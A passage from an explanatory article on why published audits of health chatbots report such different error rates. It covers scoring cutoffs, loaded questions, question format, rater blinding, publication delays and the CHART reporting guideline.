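Tiller and colleagues' scale has three levels, so the error rate is either 49.6% or 19.6%, depending on whether "somewhat problematic" answers count as errors. The two studies' strict figures are fairly close (44% and 49.6%), and so are their lenient ones. Much of the gap between "a quarter" and "half" in the headlines may therefore come from which answers each team counted as errors. However, the levels of the two scales don't correspond exactly, and the studies used different questions and mostly different models.

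The same set of answers can produce different error rates, depending on how low an answer must score to count as an error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) scored answers to 150 questions about breathing and lung disease from 0 to 4. For ChatGPT-5.5, 35% of answers scored below 4, 10% scored below 3 and 2.7% scored below 2.

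### Questions designed to draw out bad advice

Tiller and colleagues asked questions meant to strain the chatbots, such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?", which assumes that healthy people should take supplements. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the team acknowledges that this approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are. But Tiller told Health Tech World that "a lot of people are asking exactly those questions", and that someone who already believes in raw milk will phrase a search accordingly.

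Both points are reasonable. The audit is good evidence of how the chatbots handled loaded questions, but estimating an error rate for ordinary users from it would require knowing how often they ask such questions, which the audit didn't measure.

Question format mattered a great deal. Closed questions, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?", often had one correct answer, while open-ended ones usually called for a list. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. If half of the questions were open-ended, 32% of the answers to those questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions. An audit that forces short answers can therefore make the same chatbot look much safer. It would also be less realistic, since most real health questions are open-ended, as AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) points out.

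Error rates also depend on which topics an audit covers. According to Futurism's *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments*, about 25% of answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, compared with about 60% on stem cells. Answers on nutrition and athletic performance were worse still. If the audit had covered only vaccines and cancer, it would have found about a quarter of answers problematic instead of half.

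Penn State's questions came from users, but they weren't a sample of everyday use either. Participants could invent symptoms, and about a third of the entries came from people playing a medical professional. The organisers offered $2,000 in prizes for the best-rated answers and $1,000 for the submissions rated most harmful. This gave contestants reason to seek both very good and very bad answers, and it is hard to tell which way this moved the average. Most contestants were students, and 22 of the 34 came from computing departments.

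Neither study shows what happens when a worried person talks to a chatbot. In the randomised study by Bean and colleagues, chatbots working alone identified the medical problem 95% of the time. When people described the same scenarios to the chatbots in their own words, the figure fell below 35%, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Audits that use complete, well-worded questions will miss errors of this kind.

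### Does an incomplete answer count as wrong?

HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* (2026) reports that "somewhat problematic" answers lacked full context, so the 49.6% includes answers whose main fault was an omission. Tiller and colleagues also looked for false balance, where an answer presents scientific and unscientific claims as equals. When they asked which alternative therapies work better than chemotherapy, the chatbots warned that such therapies are unproven. Futurism reports that they still gave acupuncture and "cancer-fighting diets" the same consideration as chemotherapy. A rater who looked only for false statements might pass these answers.

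*Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* shows how much the error rate can depend on the definition of error. None of the 100 answers from five chatbots was harmful or contradicted a guideline, so the error rate by that definition was zero. But average agreement with the guidelines ranged from 2.63 out of 3 for ChatGPT to 1.49 for Gemini, which left out more key information.

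Studies that report unsafe answers separately find lower rates for them. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which between 21.6% and 43.2% of chatbots' answers to patients' questions were problematic, but only 5% to 13% were unsafe. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information*, on hand, foot and mouth disease, reports unsafe rates of 5% for ChatGPT and 15% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Each chatbot answered 20 questions, so ChatGPT gave one unsafe answer and Doubao gave three, a difference that could easily be chance.

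Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions, so excluding all omissions would be a mistake. An audit can instead report false statements, harmless omissions and dangerous omissions separately.

### Who rated the answers, and what did they know?

Each Penn State physician rated about 24 answers, and only one physician rated each answer. HealthBench's physicians often disagreed with each other, so comparisons between specialties, which rest on far fewer answers than the overall figure, are not very reliable. Answers about internal medicine were among the lowest rated, and Mingole and colleagues suggest that the panel, mostly internists, may have judged its own field more strictly.

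A second rater helps only if the study also reports how much the raters agreed. In *Comparative Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Education on Platelet-Rich Plasma*, five reviewers rated answers about an injection treatment on a four-level scale. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.09, barely better than chance. The study reports that 70% of the ratings for ChatGPT 3.5 were "excellent", but five different reviewers could well have given another figure.

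Knowing the source of an answer can also affect how raters judge it. A physician who distrusts chatbots may look harder for faults, and one who likes a particular product may overlook them. Each Penn State entry included the name of the model and, where relevant, the contestant's explanation of why the answer could be harmful. The paper's description of the rating doesn't mention hiding either from the physicians. If they saw this information, it could have raised their harm ratings. About a third of answers scored 3 or more for harm, more than the 24% that the study counted as inaccurate. The researchers did hide the source in a later part of the study, where medical professionals compared pairs of answers.

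Audits that rate only chatbots also can't show whether people would get better answers elsewhere. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* describes the error rate as roughly double that of human physicians, but no physicians answered the contest's questions. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* tested both experts and chatbots on weight-loss operations, and rated 17.3% of the experts' answers incorrect, compared with 5.4% of the chatbots'. The scale counted an answer as incorrect if it lacked key information, so the experts may have lost marks for brevity, as physicians did on HealthBench.

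### The chatbots have changed by the time the results appear

Tiller and colleagues tested chatbots in February 2025 and published their results 14 months later, in April 2026. Their version of ChatGPT was already old when they tested it. It was 3.5, which dates from November 2022, according to Hedrih (2026) in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*.

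Penn State's delay was longer, at about two years. The contest took place in autumn 2024, the team presented the results at a conference in June 2026, and Yesil's article appeared that October. By then, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant, which had replaced GPT-5.3 Instant on May 5, 2026, according to *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education*. Neither KTVU nor Yesil gave the date of the test, so readers would naturally assume that the figures described the chatbots of 2026.

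The delay also makes it hard to settle disputes with developers. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reported that chatbots had underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergency cases. That rate covers only emergencies, so it isn't comparable with an error rate for all questions. According to WYSU (2026), the company argued that it had since corrected some of the problems, a claim nobody can check without rerunning the test.

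Older results probably understate the accuracy of current models. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven vaccine myths, and all three consistently rejected them. In the study of respiratory questions, raters who didn't know which model had written each answer judged 88% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers clinically acceptable, but only 74% of Grok 4.1's. Vaccines were already one of the chatbots' best topics in Tiller and colleagues' audit, so some of the improvement may come from easier questions, though these studies can't show how much.

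Most people use free versions, as ScienceAlert notes, while the strongest models often require a subscription. This is a good reason to test free versions and the main argument for taking the older results seriously, but it is a weak defence of figures from ChatGPT 3.5, since free users in 2026 probably get a much newer model. The best way to measure the change would be to put Tiller and colleagues' 50 questions to the current free and paid versions and have experts grade the answers on the same scale, without knowing which version wrote them.

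### What should an audit state?

In July 2025, *The BMJ* published CHART (Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool), a reporting guideline for studies of chatbots' health advice. Under its checklist, researchers should report the model and version, the source of the prompts, the dates and places of the queries, and the route of access, such as a public website or an API. They should also report how they defined a good answer, who judged the answers, and whether the judges knew where the answers came from.

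*Large language models for late-life depression* (2026) notes that public chatbots show users a model name but not the exact version. The researchers instead reported the displayed name and the type of subscription, and tested only models released by July 1, 2026. They used paid subscriptions for ChatGPT and Gemini and the free version of Doubao, so the results for ChatGPT and Gemini may not apply to free users.

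Two audits can follow the checklist and still produce figures that can't be compared, because it doesn't require the same questions or the same definition of an error. Publishing the number of answers at each level of the scale would help most, since readers could then choose their own cutoff for what counts as an error. Audits should also report each chatbot separately, especially when some gave more answers than others. Penn State's 76.2% mainly reflects Gemini 1.5 Pro, which produced about two thirds of the answers. ChatGPT-4o scored 84.6%, but with only 26 answers, its true rate could plausibly be between 66% and 94%.

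Reporting results separately for open-ended and closed questions would show how much the question format affected the overall result. Researchers should also publish the questions and full answers so that others can regrade the answers on a different scale or ask a newer model the same questions.

With these details, Penn State's headline might have read: "In autumn 2024, contestants at one university submitted 140 answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro. One physician rated each answer, and 73.6% scored at least 3 out of 5 for validity."
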